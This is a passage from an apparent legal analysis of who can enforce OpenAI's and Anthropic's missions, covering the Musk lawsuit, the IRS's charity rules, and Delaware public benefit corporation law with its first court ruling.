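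Musk did better in January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled that he had standing and sent the dispute over the conditions to trial. She relied partly on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Its 1959 edition did not let people who create charitable trusts enforce them, but the 2012 edition does.

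OpenAI had also argued that Musk lost any right to sue by giving through intermediaries. Much of the money came from donor-advised funds, which legally own what a donor puts in but usually follow the donor's advice about where to send it. The judge rejected the argument, partly because so many people now give this way that accepting it would leave a large share of charitable trusts with fewer people able to enforce them.

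In a footnote to the same order, Gonzalez Rogers held that section 5142 applies to OpenAI although it is chartered in Delaware, because it had built up its charitable assets in California and had its main office and activities there. No attorney general has tested this question against OpenAI, but Musk did. The ruling would help California's attorney general in a future case, although state courts need not follow a federal trial judge. Her reasoning that section 5142 also covers Musk is more open to attack, because the section does not mention donors. She relied on a special interest in the trust and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", meaning one similar to an interest under a contract.

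### What the jury decided

The trial lasted three weeks and included testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk told the jurors the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity". He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

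On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. DW (2026) quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

Some of that evidence had come out before the trial. Musk had testified that he suspected a swindle as early as 2017. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk publicly complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk replied that the change was gradual and that its full extent became clear only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

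The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman betrayed it, or whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. Some of the evidence on those points was uncomfortable for OpenAI. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if the founders changed its form three months later.

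Musk's argument about gradual change points to a wider weakness in private enforcement. A charity can drift from its purpose over several years through steps that each look defensible. A donor who sues early may have little evidence, but waiting for more may mean missing the deadline to sue. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* likewise concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

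Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026 there was no news that he had filed an appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The case may also continue in the trial court, where Musk's antitrust claims belong to a second phase. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported after the verdict that both sides had turned their attention to that phase. Federal appeals usually wait until the judge has dealt with every claim, unless the judge allows part of the case to be appealed early.

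### Three years for Musk, ten for California

The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so that claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit.

California's attorney general has much longer to sue. *Government Code section 12596* allows ten years from the date a claim arises, including claims against anyone who aided the breach. In 2019 OpenAI moved substantially all the intellectual property it had developed, and all its employees, from the charity to the for-profit arm. If that was a breach, the state could probably sue over it until 2029, long after Musk's time had run out. The California memorandum leaves that option open, but OpenAI would surely argue that the state knew about the transfer when it signed the memorandum.

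It is less clear that a relator would get the full ten years, because the section applies to actions "brought by the Attorney General", and a relator sues in the public's name but at private expense.

### Rivals who go to the regulators

In April 2026, as the trial approached, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk. Anyone can make such a request, but it gives them no standing to sue and no control over what the attorneys general do. Charity law probably would have been of little use against Musk because he had left OpenAI's board eight years earlier, so an investigation would have needed another basis, such as competition law.

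Musk and OpenAI each had commercial reasons to want the other under investigation or in court. After the verdict, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called Musk's suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Michigan Public, 2026). A commercial motive does not make an accusation false, and rivals can afford lawyers that most donors and former employees cannot. But an attorney general who acts on one AI company's complaint about another has to check whether the public has a stake in it, and small offices have little time for that.

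### If a director loses the seat after voting to stop a release

A director of the OpenAI Foundation might vote to halt a dangerous model, lose the vote, and be removed by the other directors a week later. Whether that person can sue may depend on whether they filed the suit before they were removed.

The California Supreme Court considered a similar sequence of events in *Turner*. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a San Diego charity, and opposed a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. She sued the other four directors in May 2017. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, and nobody nominated her. The lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it. Guerrero reasoned that directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a lawsuit by voting out the person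 who had brought it.

The OpenAI director could therefore keep a California case going by filing it before being removed. The case could include a claim under California's *Corporations Code section 5223*, which lets a director or the attorney general ask a court to remove a director. A director who filed after removal would be in a much weaker position, because *Turner* requires the plaintiff to hold the seat when the case begins. The American Law Institute's Restatement on charities would let directors sue even then if they lost their seats for trying to correct the harm. Guerrero mentioned that rule but did not need to adopt it, since Turner had filed in time. A director who did not file in time could still apply to become a relator.

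A Delaware court would probably dismiss the director's suit even if it were filed before the removal. Under *Wier*, only the attorney general can bring these cases, and in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a for-profit company sue on its behalf. The Court of Chancery can decide whether a removal followed the charity's own rules, and might reinstate the director, but that would not settle whether the release violated the charity's mission.

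The director would also have to prove a breach of duty, and losing a vote is not evidence of one. But on timing alone, a dissenter who expects to be voted out has good reason to sue in California before the removal vote. Colleagues who expect a lawsuit therefore have reason to hold that vote before the one on the model.

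## The IRS and the conditions of tax exemption

The IRS can open an examination of the OpenAI Foundation without a complaint from a director, a donor or a state. But it enforces only the conditions for exemption from income tax, which a charity can meet while pursuing its mission badly.

### What section 501(c)(3) requires

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts organisations with charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes. An organisation's founding document must limit it to those purposes and dedicate its assets to them. The statute also requires the organisation to operate "exclusively" for those purposes, which Treasury regulations interpret as "primarily". A charity may do only limited lobbying and may not take sides in elections.

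The statute also forbids private inurement, which occurs when a charity's value flows to insiders such as its founders or directors. A separate limit on private benefit covers insiders and outsiders alike, but the IRS objects only when the benefit is more than incidental to the charitable work. A firm that sells computers to a charity, for example, benefits only incidentally. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a school for campaign workers because it mainly benefited Republican candidates and groups, even though no insider had profited.

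Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that OpenAI's restructuring could set a precedent for start-ups to evade taxes. Founders might collect tax-deductible gifts while a venture is young, then move its value to investors. The main question for the IRS would be whether the charity received fair value for what it gave up.

The restructuring also made the business's commercial conduct less likely to endanger the Foundation's tax exemption. The for-profit arm began in 2019 as a limited partnership, and the IRS generally treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners. A charity in a partnership with investors therefore risks its exemption if it cannot make the business put the charitable purpose first. The Group is now a corporation, which tax law generally treats as separate from its stockholders unless they run its daily affairs.

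### When an insider takes too much

For decades, the IRS's main options were to revoke a charity's exemption or do nothing. In 1996 Congress added section 4958, which taxes insiders who profit from an excess benefit transaction. Insiders include anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity in the five years before the transaction, their close relatives, and companies in which such people hold more than 35 percent.

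Suppose a director sells a charity a software licence worth $6 million for $10 million. The excess benefit is $4 million.

| What is due | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the excess | $4 million, plus interest | The director, to the charity |
| First tax, 25 percent of the excess | $1 million | The director, to the IRS |
| Second tax, 200 percent, if the director does not return the excess in time | $8 million | The director, to the IRS |
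| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the deal, 10 percent | $400,000, but the law caps it at $20,000 | Those managers together, to the IRS |

A director who gains $4 million from an unfair deal with the charity and repays it promptly owes $1 million in tax and some interest, and the IRS can waive the tax if the mistake had a reasonable cause. If the director refuses to repay, the tax rises to $9 million and the $4 million is still due. The charity pays none of the tax. If directors with no interest in the deal approved it, relied on comparable prices and recorded their reasons at the time, the law presumes that the price was fair unless the IRS shows otherwise.

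This is harder to apply to OpenAI because the disputed deals involve the Group, not the Foundation. Besides the Cerebras contract, the *OpenAI Report Card* lists Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman holds about $1.7 billion and which has discussed selling power to OpenAI. It also lists Sierra, an OpenAI business partner whose chief executive, Bret Taylor, chairs OpenAI's board.

Section 4958 also covers benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, which for a corporation means holding more than half the stock by vote or value. The Foundation's 26 percent stake is too small to meet the test by value, but its right to appoint every Group director gives the IRS a good argument that the Foundation has control by vote. The IRS would then have to show that the Group paid too much, and the advocates have not shown that any price was unfair.

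### Public charity or private foundation

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation in tax law. Private foundations usually get their money from one family or company, and they face stricter rules than public charities. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring.

The OpenAI Foundation claimed public charity status in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. A charity usually qualifies if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. The Foundation reported 86.75 percent public support, but its total support was only $8.9 million. The calculation excludes increases in the value of shares and profits from selling them, so a charity with a very large shareholding can pass the test with a few million dollars in gifts.

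Dividends and interest count toward total support, so the Foundation could fail the public support test if the Group starts paying dividends, or if the Foundation sells shares and earns interest on the proceeds. On the 2024 figures, a single $100 million dividend would have cut the public share of its support to about 7 percent. A charity that fails the test two years running can become a private foundation, unless it qualifies as a public charity some other way.

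Becoming a private foundation would threaten the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI. Under section 4943, a private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, or 35 percent if unrelated people control the company. The regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's whole board, so it would be far over the limit no matter how little equity it owned. The tax on the excess holding starts at 10 percent of its value and rises to 200 percent if the foundation does not dispose of it in time.

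A private foundation must also pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year, and it may not make most kinds of deals with its insiders, even at a fair price. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports complaints from other nonprofits that the OpenAI Foundation has no such payout duty. Under that rule, the Foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year if its whole stake in OpenAI counted. Applying private foundation rules to it, as some critics want, would probably secure the payouts but end charitable control of OpenAI. Denmark, by contrast, allows the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which some observers compare with OpenAI's, to control a drug company while making large, regular grants.

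### What the annual returns disclose

Charities file a yearly return that is public by law. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or 0.025 percent of those holdings. Its giving has since grown. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, which attributes its figures to the Foundation's latest tax filing, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months.

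A year earlier the Foundation reported net assets of just $14 million, because its balance sheet showed no value for its interest in the business. Altman signed that return under penalty of perjury in November 2025. In it, the Foundation answered "No" to questions about excess benefit transactions and business dealings with insiders. Those answers are consistent with the Cerebras, Helion and Sierra complaints, because the question about dealings concerned the Foundation's own contracts.

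The Foundation counted eight of its nine directors as independent. Related companies, not the charity, paid the directors' fees, including $140,000 each to Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Susan Desmond-Hellmann. The IRS's definition of independence permits reasonable fees for board service, but under this arrangement the business pays the directors who oversee it.

OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Its return for 2023 described the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 version keeps the benefit to humanity but omits "safely" and the clause about financial return. The change is unlikely to matter to the IRS, which, like the California memorandum, relies on the founding document.

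### Why outsiders cannot make the IRS act

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS on Form 13909. The IRS may acknowledge the complaint and then say nothing more, because section 6103, the tax confidentiality law, bars it from revealing whether it opened an examination. Employees who report unpaid tax can receive a share of what the IRS collects in large cases, but neither they nor other complainants can compel it to investigate. Section 7217 makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

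Courts offer outsiders little help in challenging the IRS's exemption decisions. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged an IRS ruling that let hospitals keep charitable status while giving such patients little beyond emergency care. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, because the hospitals might have turned them away even without the ruling, and might give up the exemption if the patients won. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), parents of Black schoolchildren claimed that the IRS was failing to deny exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools. The Court accepted that losing the chance of an integrated education was a real injury, but held that the parents also lacked standing because the link between that injury and the IRS's conduct was too weak.

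Someone who fears OpenAI's models would have an even weaker case. They would have to show that the IRS's leniency towards the Foundation had injured them and that enforcement would help, but the Group could build the same models whether or not the Foundation paid tax. A charity can go to court if the IRS revokes its exemption, but judges can almost never review a decision not to act against one.

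### Staff and examinations

The IRS's exempt organisations office oversees about 1.9 million entities. It had 868 employees in fiscal 2025, up from 550 in 2021, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). That count includes people who had already agreed to leave. The wider division lost about 32 percent of its staff, and if the office lost the same share, about 590 people would remain.

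The office completed more examinations in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but 15 percent fewer than in 2021. Over the same four years, revocations after an examination fell from 94 to 44, which is about one for every 43,000 organisations. The IRS also closed 145,202 new applications in fiscal 2025 and approved 88.6 percent of them, according to its *Service to taxpayers*.

Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) reports that examinations of charities, retirement plans, government bodies and tax-exempt bonds together rose 12.85 percent in fiscal 2025. But examinations had fallen in six of the previous eight years, and by the firm's figures the 2025 total was less than half the 2016 level.

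Before the restructuring, Aprill and Chan Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that depleted budgets would make it hard for state and federal regulators to protect OpenAI's charitable interests. The office's budget grew from $72 million in 2021 to $117.5 million in 2025, partly with special funding that Congress has since cut back. Examining the Foundation would still be a very large job, since agents would have to value unlisted shares and trace contracts among several companies.

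### What the IRS cannot reach

Anthropic is a taxable company, and its status as a public benefit corporation does not exempt it from federal tax. The IRS can audit its tax returns but cannot use the rules for charities to oversee its board. The same limit applies to the Long-Term Benefit Trust unless the trust is tax-exempt, and a purpose trust does not become exempt just by having a public-spirited aim.

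Even in overseeing the Foundation, the IRS does not judge whether OpenAI is developing AI safely. The closest legal basis for doing so would be *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), in which the Supreme Court upheld the loss of tax exemption for a university that banned interracial dating. The Court held that a charity may not violate established public policy, but said the IRS should act on that ground only when there is no doubt about the policy. The United States has no such settled policy on how much risk an AI developer may take.

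Revocation would also hurt the people the charity is meant to serve. If the Foundation lost its exemption and then sold holdings worth $167 billion, it could owe up to about $35 billion in corporate tax at the 21 percent rate. State law would still require the Foundation to use whatever remained for its charitable purpose.

### If the Foundation gives up part of its stake

Suppose bankers preparing OpenAI's listing advise that investors would pay more for the shares if the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owned less of the company. Whether reducing its stake would create a tax problem depends mainly on what the Foundation gets in return.

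If the Group issues new shares at a fair price, the Foundation owns a smaller percentage of the Group but its holding keeps its value, so there is no tax problem. The Foundation could also sell some of its own shares at the offering price, since public charities generally pay no tax on gains from such sales. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

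Private benefit becomes a question if the Foundation gives up shares for too little. At the restructuring, its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company. If the Foundation handed back shares equal to 2 percent of the company for nothing, and the Group canceled them, the Foundation would own about 24.5 percent. At the same company value, about $7.6 billion would pass to the other stockholders, mostly Microsoft, other investors and employees. A Foundation director who owned 0.1 percent of the Group would gain about $10 million. If the IRS treated that as an excess benefit, the director would owe about $2.5 million in tax, and about $20 million more if they did not repay the gain.

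The Foundation could answer that its concession made the listing possible and raised the value of the shares it kept. That would be true only if the concession made the company about 6 percent more valuable. The IRS would find the argument hard to rebut if the Foundation had obtained an independent valuation before the deal and approval from directors who owned no Group shares. The IRS would have a much better case if the directors had relied on the word of executives who stood to gain.

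The 2025 restructuring raises the same issue. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition that campaigned against it, write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Delaware's attorney general did have an investment bank analyse the deal, but the state's decision not to object does not bind the IRS. The agency generally has three years after a charity files its return to assess the excess benefit tax, or six if the return did not disclose the deal, so it probably has until at least late 2029 to assess the tax on the restructuring.

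## The Delaware Court of Chancery and the duty to balance profit and purpose

Tax law gives the IRS no authority over how a taxable company's directors treat its mission. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors' duties come mainly from Delaware corporation law. Disputes about those duties usually go to the Delaware Court of Chancery.

### A court that waits for a plaintiff

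The Court of Chancery takes its name from the English court that enforced trusts. A single judge, either the chancellor or a vice chancellor, hears each case, and appeals go directly to the Delaware Supreme Court. The judge can block a transaction, undo one, award money, order a company to open its records, or decide who is lawfully a director.

The Court of Chancery has no investigators and cannot open a case itself. No Delaware official is specifically responsible for enforcing a public benefit corporation's stated benefit. The attorney general can seek to revoke the charters of business corporations as well as charities, but a judge reluctant to dissolve a nonprofit would be even more reluctant to dissolve a company worth a trillion dollars. In practice, the court will consider whether a company has neglected its mission only if a stockholder sues.

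### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules for PBCs in sections 361 to 368 of title 8. Section 361 makes a PBC subject to all the ordinary corporate rules except where the later sections differ.

Under section 362, the company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be a positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders, or a reduction in negative effects on them. The second kind suits a company whose own product may be dangerous. Nobody reviews whether the benefit is worthwhile or the company is likely to achieve it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good as its public benefit.

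Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. It does not rank or weight these interests.

The same section limits the duty. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the stated benefit or are affected by the company. Someone injured by a product may have other claims, but cannot sue the directors for balancing badly. A director satisfies the duty to the stockholders and the company if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

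Two further protections limit directors' personal liability. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of awarding damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. Most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that spares directors from damages for mere carelessness, so a director who balances badly will rarely pay damages.

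Section 366 requires a report to stockholders at least every two years. It must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company assesses its own performance. A charter or bylaws can require yearly reports, publication or an outside certifier, but the statute does not. OpenAI has a stricter duty only because the California memorandum requires the Group to report publicly every year.

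### Permission to pursue a mission and the duty to put it first

Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its PBC status gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects when deciding, for example, whether to deploy an AI system. The term is accurate because directors must consider the mission but do not have to give it priority.

Suppose one board delays a model for three months to make it safer and gives up $5 billion in sales, while another, with the same charter and test results, releases its model on time and makes the sales. The statute protects both decisions if the directors informed themselves and had no conflicts, so it leaves the choice to them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

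The permission to balance profit and purpose is useful, but it changes less than people might expect. The directors of an ordinary company can usually justify delaying a dangerous product, because a disaster would hurt stockholders too. The public benefit corporation form helps most when a company is sold, because Delaware law then expects an ordinary company's directors to seek the best price, which leaves them much less room to consider other goals.

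A company can bind itself more tightly than the statute does. OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. A claim that directors broke this rule might also avoid some of the statute's protections, because the plaintiff would be enforcing a specific charter term instead of the general duty to balance. No court has considered this question.

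### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 requires plaintiffs who want to enforce the balancing duty to own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

| Company | Total value | Worth of 2 percent | What plaintiffs need |
|---|---|---|---|
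| Unlisted PBC | $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Small listed PBC | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic at its offering price | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |

The $2 million rule applies once a listed company is worth more than $100 million. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the $83 offering price. At that price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each, worth $8,300 a person, could reach the threshold together. If the price fell to $40, they would need 50,000 shares.

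OpenAI Group is unlisted, so the first row of the table applies to its shareholders. At the $500 billion value implied by the restructuring, only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could sue alone, though employees could try to pool their shares. If OpenAI lists in 2027 as it plans, the minimum stake needed to sue will fall from billions of dollars to $2 million. A listing would therefore create thousands of new potential plaintiffs, although it is usually described as a threat to a company's mission.

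According to a textbook on Open Casebook, stockholders in an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf. It is odd that directors' duties are harder to enforce in a public benefit corporation, the form meant to broaden them. The likely reason is that the balancing duty is vague, and without a threshold anyone with one share and a grievance about the environment or AI could sue the board.

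The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) gave section 367 the heading "Derivative suits". The current section also covers "any other type of action", so a small stockholder cannot avoid the minimum shareholding by suing in their own name. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also have owned stock at the time of the decision they complain about, so a campaign group cannot buy shares after a bad release to sue over it.

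Stockholders who own enough stock to sue usually have little interest in putting the mission ahead of profit. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a fund for public benefit, which may be an exception. Five percent would be worth $75 billion at the offering price, far more than section 367 requires. It is unclear whether the fund would sue the company that endowed it.

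### The first decision

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its courts issued no written ruling on PBC directors' duties until 29 July 2026. By then, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed their shares or planned to do so soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

The ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Early in 2025, MPower was about to fall below the cash balance that its debt agreements required. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered $20 million in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at a little over $2 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would give the lenders nearly 85 percent of the company.

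MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for other offers. Stockholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Holders of nearly 30 percent of the stock then sued the three directors for breach of duty and the lenders for helping them.

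Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case before the plaintiffs could gather evidence. He held that directors selling control of a PBC don't have to get the highest price, because the statute tells them to balance price against other interests. He did not decide whether a court should ask if the directors' balancing was reasonable, which would be a stricter review than an ordinary business decision gets.

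The plaintiffs lost in any event because they could not overcome the statute's protection for directors. They conceded that the three directors were independent and had not been grossly negligent. They alleged that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal, which concerned only one of the three interests the directors had to balance. In a later brief, they argued that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, but they had not put this in their complaint and had no facts to support it. Cook pointed out that they could have asked for the company's records before suing but chose not to.

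The decision was also not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would make it. Cook treated that phrase as the old test for corporate waste, under which a company must get essentially nothing for what it gives up, but MPower got money it urgently needed.

The ruling also protects people other than the directors. If the directors satisfy section 365, there is no breach, so nobody can be liable for helping them commit one. This would protect, for example, an investor who pressed an AI company to release a model early.

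In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) call the protection a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the courts' long-standing practice of deferring to informed and disinterested decisions. They advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues expect boards to have "significant protection and flexibility". These lawyers have corporate clients, and the second group's firm appears on Anthropic's offering documents, but their reading fits the opinion. Following Greco and Guarnera's advice would make a later suit harder to win, since a paragraph in the minutes may be enough to show that some balancing took place.

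Still, the case offers little guidance on missions, because the plaintiffs wanted a better deal for stockholders and never alleged that MPower had neglected its students. It is also one trial judge's decision, based on unusually generous concessions, and the Delaware Supreme Court has yet to rule on how PBC directors must balance profit and purpose. No court has decided a claim that a PBC's directors sacrificed its public benefit for profit. As of early December 2026, no stockholder had been publicly reported to have brought such a claim against OpenAI or Anthropic.

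### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025, S.B. 21 amended Delaware's corporation law. It did not change the PBC sections, which the legislature last amended in 2020, so the 2 percent and $2 million ownership thresholds for suing remain in force. But S.B. 21 affects suits against PBCs because the general rules also apply to PBCs.

The new section 144 covers deals in which a director, an officer or a controlling stockholder has a personal interest. A court generally cannot block such a deal or award damages over it if informed, disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. A fair vote of the disinterested stockholders can have the same effect. A deal in which a controlling stockholder takes the company private needs both kinds of approval to be protected. Simmerman and colleagues note that the Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the new rules. The rules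 could matter for contracts between an AI company and a business in which one of its executives has invested, but they have little to do with the release of a model, which usually involves no deal with another party.

The change to section 220, on access to records, matters more for safety. Any stockholder, however small, can ask to inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing of which there is some credible evidence. Before 2025, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails. The amended section limits most requests to a list of formal records, including the charter, board and committee minutes, and materials directors received for their decisions. A judge can order more only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has no minutes.

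A stockholder could therefore obtain a safety researcher's warning if it went to the board, but probably not if it went only to an executive. This gives companies a bad incentive to keep such warnings from the board. Cook faulted the MPower investors for not asking for records, but stockholders who do ask will now see less. A judge might also refuse a stockholder whose only aim is to bring a balancing suit that section 367 would bar, so small holders would do better to band together before they ask.

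### How a company leaves the form

A company remains a PBC only as long as its voting stockholders want it to. Delaware's original act let stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC demand the appraised value of their shares in cash, according to the text published by the Delaware General Assembly. It also required a two-thirds vote for a company to stop being a PBC. In 2017, section 363 still had a heading about required votes and appraisal rights.

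Since 2020, Delaware has not required a special vote for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to give up that status. The board can propose an amendment removing the public benefit from the charter, and holders of a majority of the voting power can approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Section 363 now contains only a ban on mergers between PBCs and nonprofits without stock. That ban would stop OpenAI's Foundation from merging directly into the Group, but it doesn't prevent any company from giving up PBC status.

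At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote would be enough to pass the amendment without any outside investor's support, if no other class had a veto. But the board would first have to propose it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to choose most of the directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation must approve a change to the Group's mission, so it could probably block an exit. California would also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed.

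Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has already given up its benefit corporation status. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the law resembles Delaware's and also lets stockholders decide whether to exit. The company said it aimed to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada required more disclosure than Delaware does, through a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report.

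xAI ended its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which credits CNBC for the discovery. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, in an earlier case that he later withdrew. The public learned of xAI's change from state filings more than a year later. A private company with a few friendly investors can drop its commitment without giving outsiders a chance to object. Anthropic could not do so as quietly, because a listed company has to tell its stockholders what they are voting on.

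### A release against the safety staff's advice

Suppose a listed public benefit corporation (PBC) has an AI model that may help criminals break into computer networks. The company's safety staff want eight more weeks of testing. A rival then launches a similar model, and large customers begin to leave. The directors read a ten-page memo from the safety staff, question its author for an hour, and vote to release the model the next day. A pension fund that has held $50 million of the stock for two years thinks the directors put money ahead of the mission, and sues.

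The fund meets the requirements of section 367 because it owns 25 times the minimum and held the shares when the board voted. The balancing duty applies because the decision clearly involves all three interests.

The stockholder's first serious problem is whether it may sue on the company's behalf. If the release caused any harm that corporate law recognizes, it harmed the company, through lawsuits or lost trust, so the claim is probably derivative. A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless because at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. Directors who risk paying damages themselves might not be impartial. But directors who failed to balance profit and purpose, and had no conflict of interest, would owe no damages if the charter has the usual clause protecting them. A judge would probably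 conclude that these directors could consider the request fairly, and they would presumably refuse it.

The fund might instead try to sue in its own name, but it would then have to point to an injury separate from the company's. That would be difficult if the share price had risen on news of the release.

If the case gets past this stage, the fund must give reasons to think that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wildly unreasonable. The safety memo, which looks like the fund's best evidence, also proves that the directors knew of the danger, and that is most of what "informed" means. In a case without a sale of control, the fund would probably have to show gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness. An hour of questions and a ten-page memo may be too little before a release of this kind, but they are far more than no inquiry at all.

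A conflict of interest would be no easier to show. Even if the directors own very valuable company stock, the statute doesn't treat that alone as a conflict. The fund would have a stronger case if several directors had bonuses that depended on the launch date, or worked for an investor whose contract required the new model.

The remaining argument is that no sensible person would have approved the release. But the company kept its customers in return, and the directors would say that falling behind would hurt the mission because a safety-minded company with no customers has no influence. Anthropic has made a similar argument about competition. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors in its offering document that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage to use AI to improve its own AI. Many critics of the industry consider this reasoning self-serving, but a judge would not call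 it irrational.

The fund would therefore probably lose, either because the board was entitled to refuse the suit or because the directors had listened to the people they overruled. The fund would have a stronger case if executives had kept the memo from the board and the minutes showed that directors discussed only revenue. It could then argue that the board never informed itself about the public benefit or the people at risk. Cook's opinion supports the idea that directors must learn about all three interests. If the directors had knowingly broken a law on AI safety, the fund might not need the balancing duty, because Delaware doesn't protect directors who choose to break the law.

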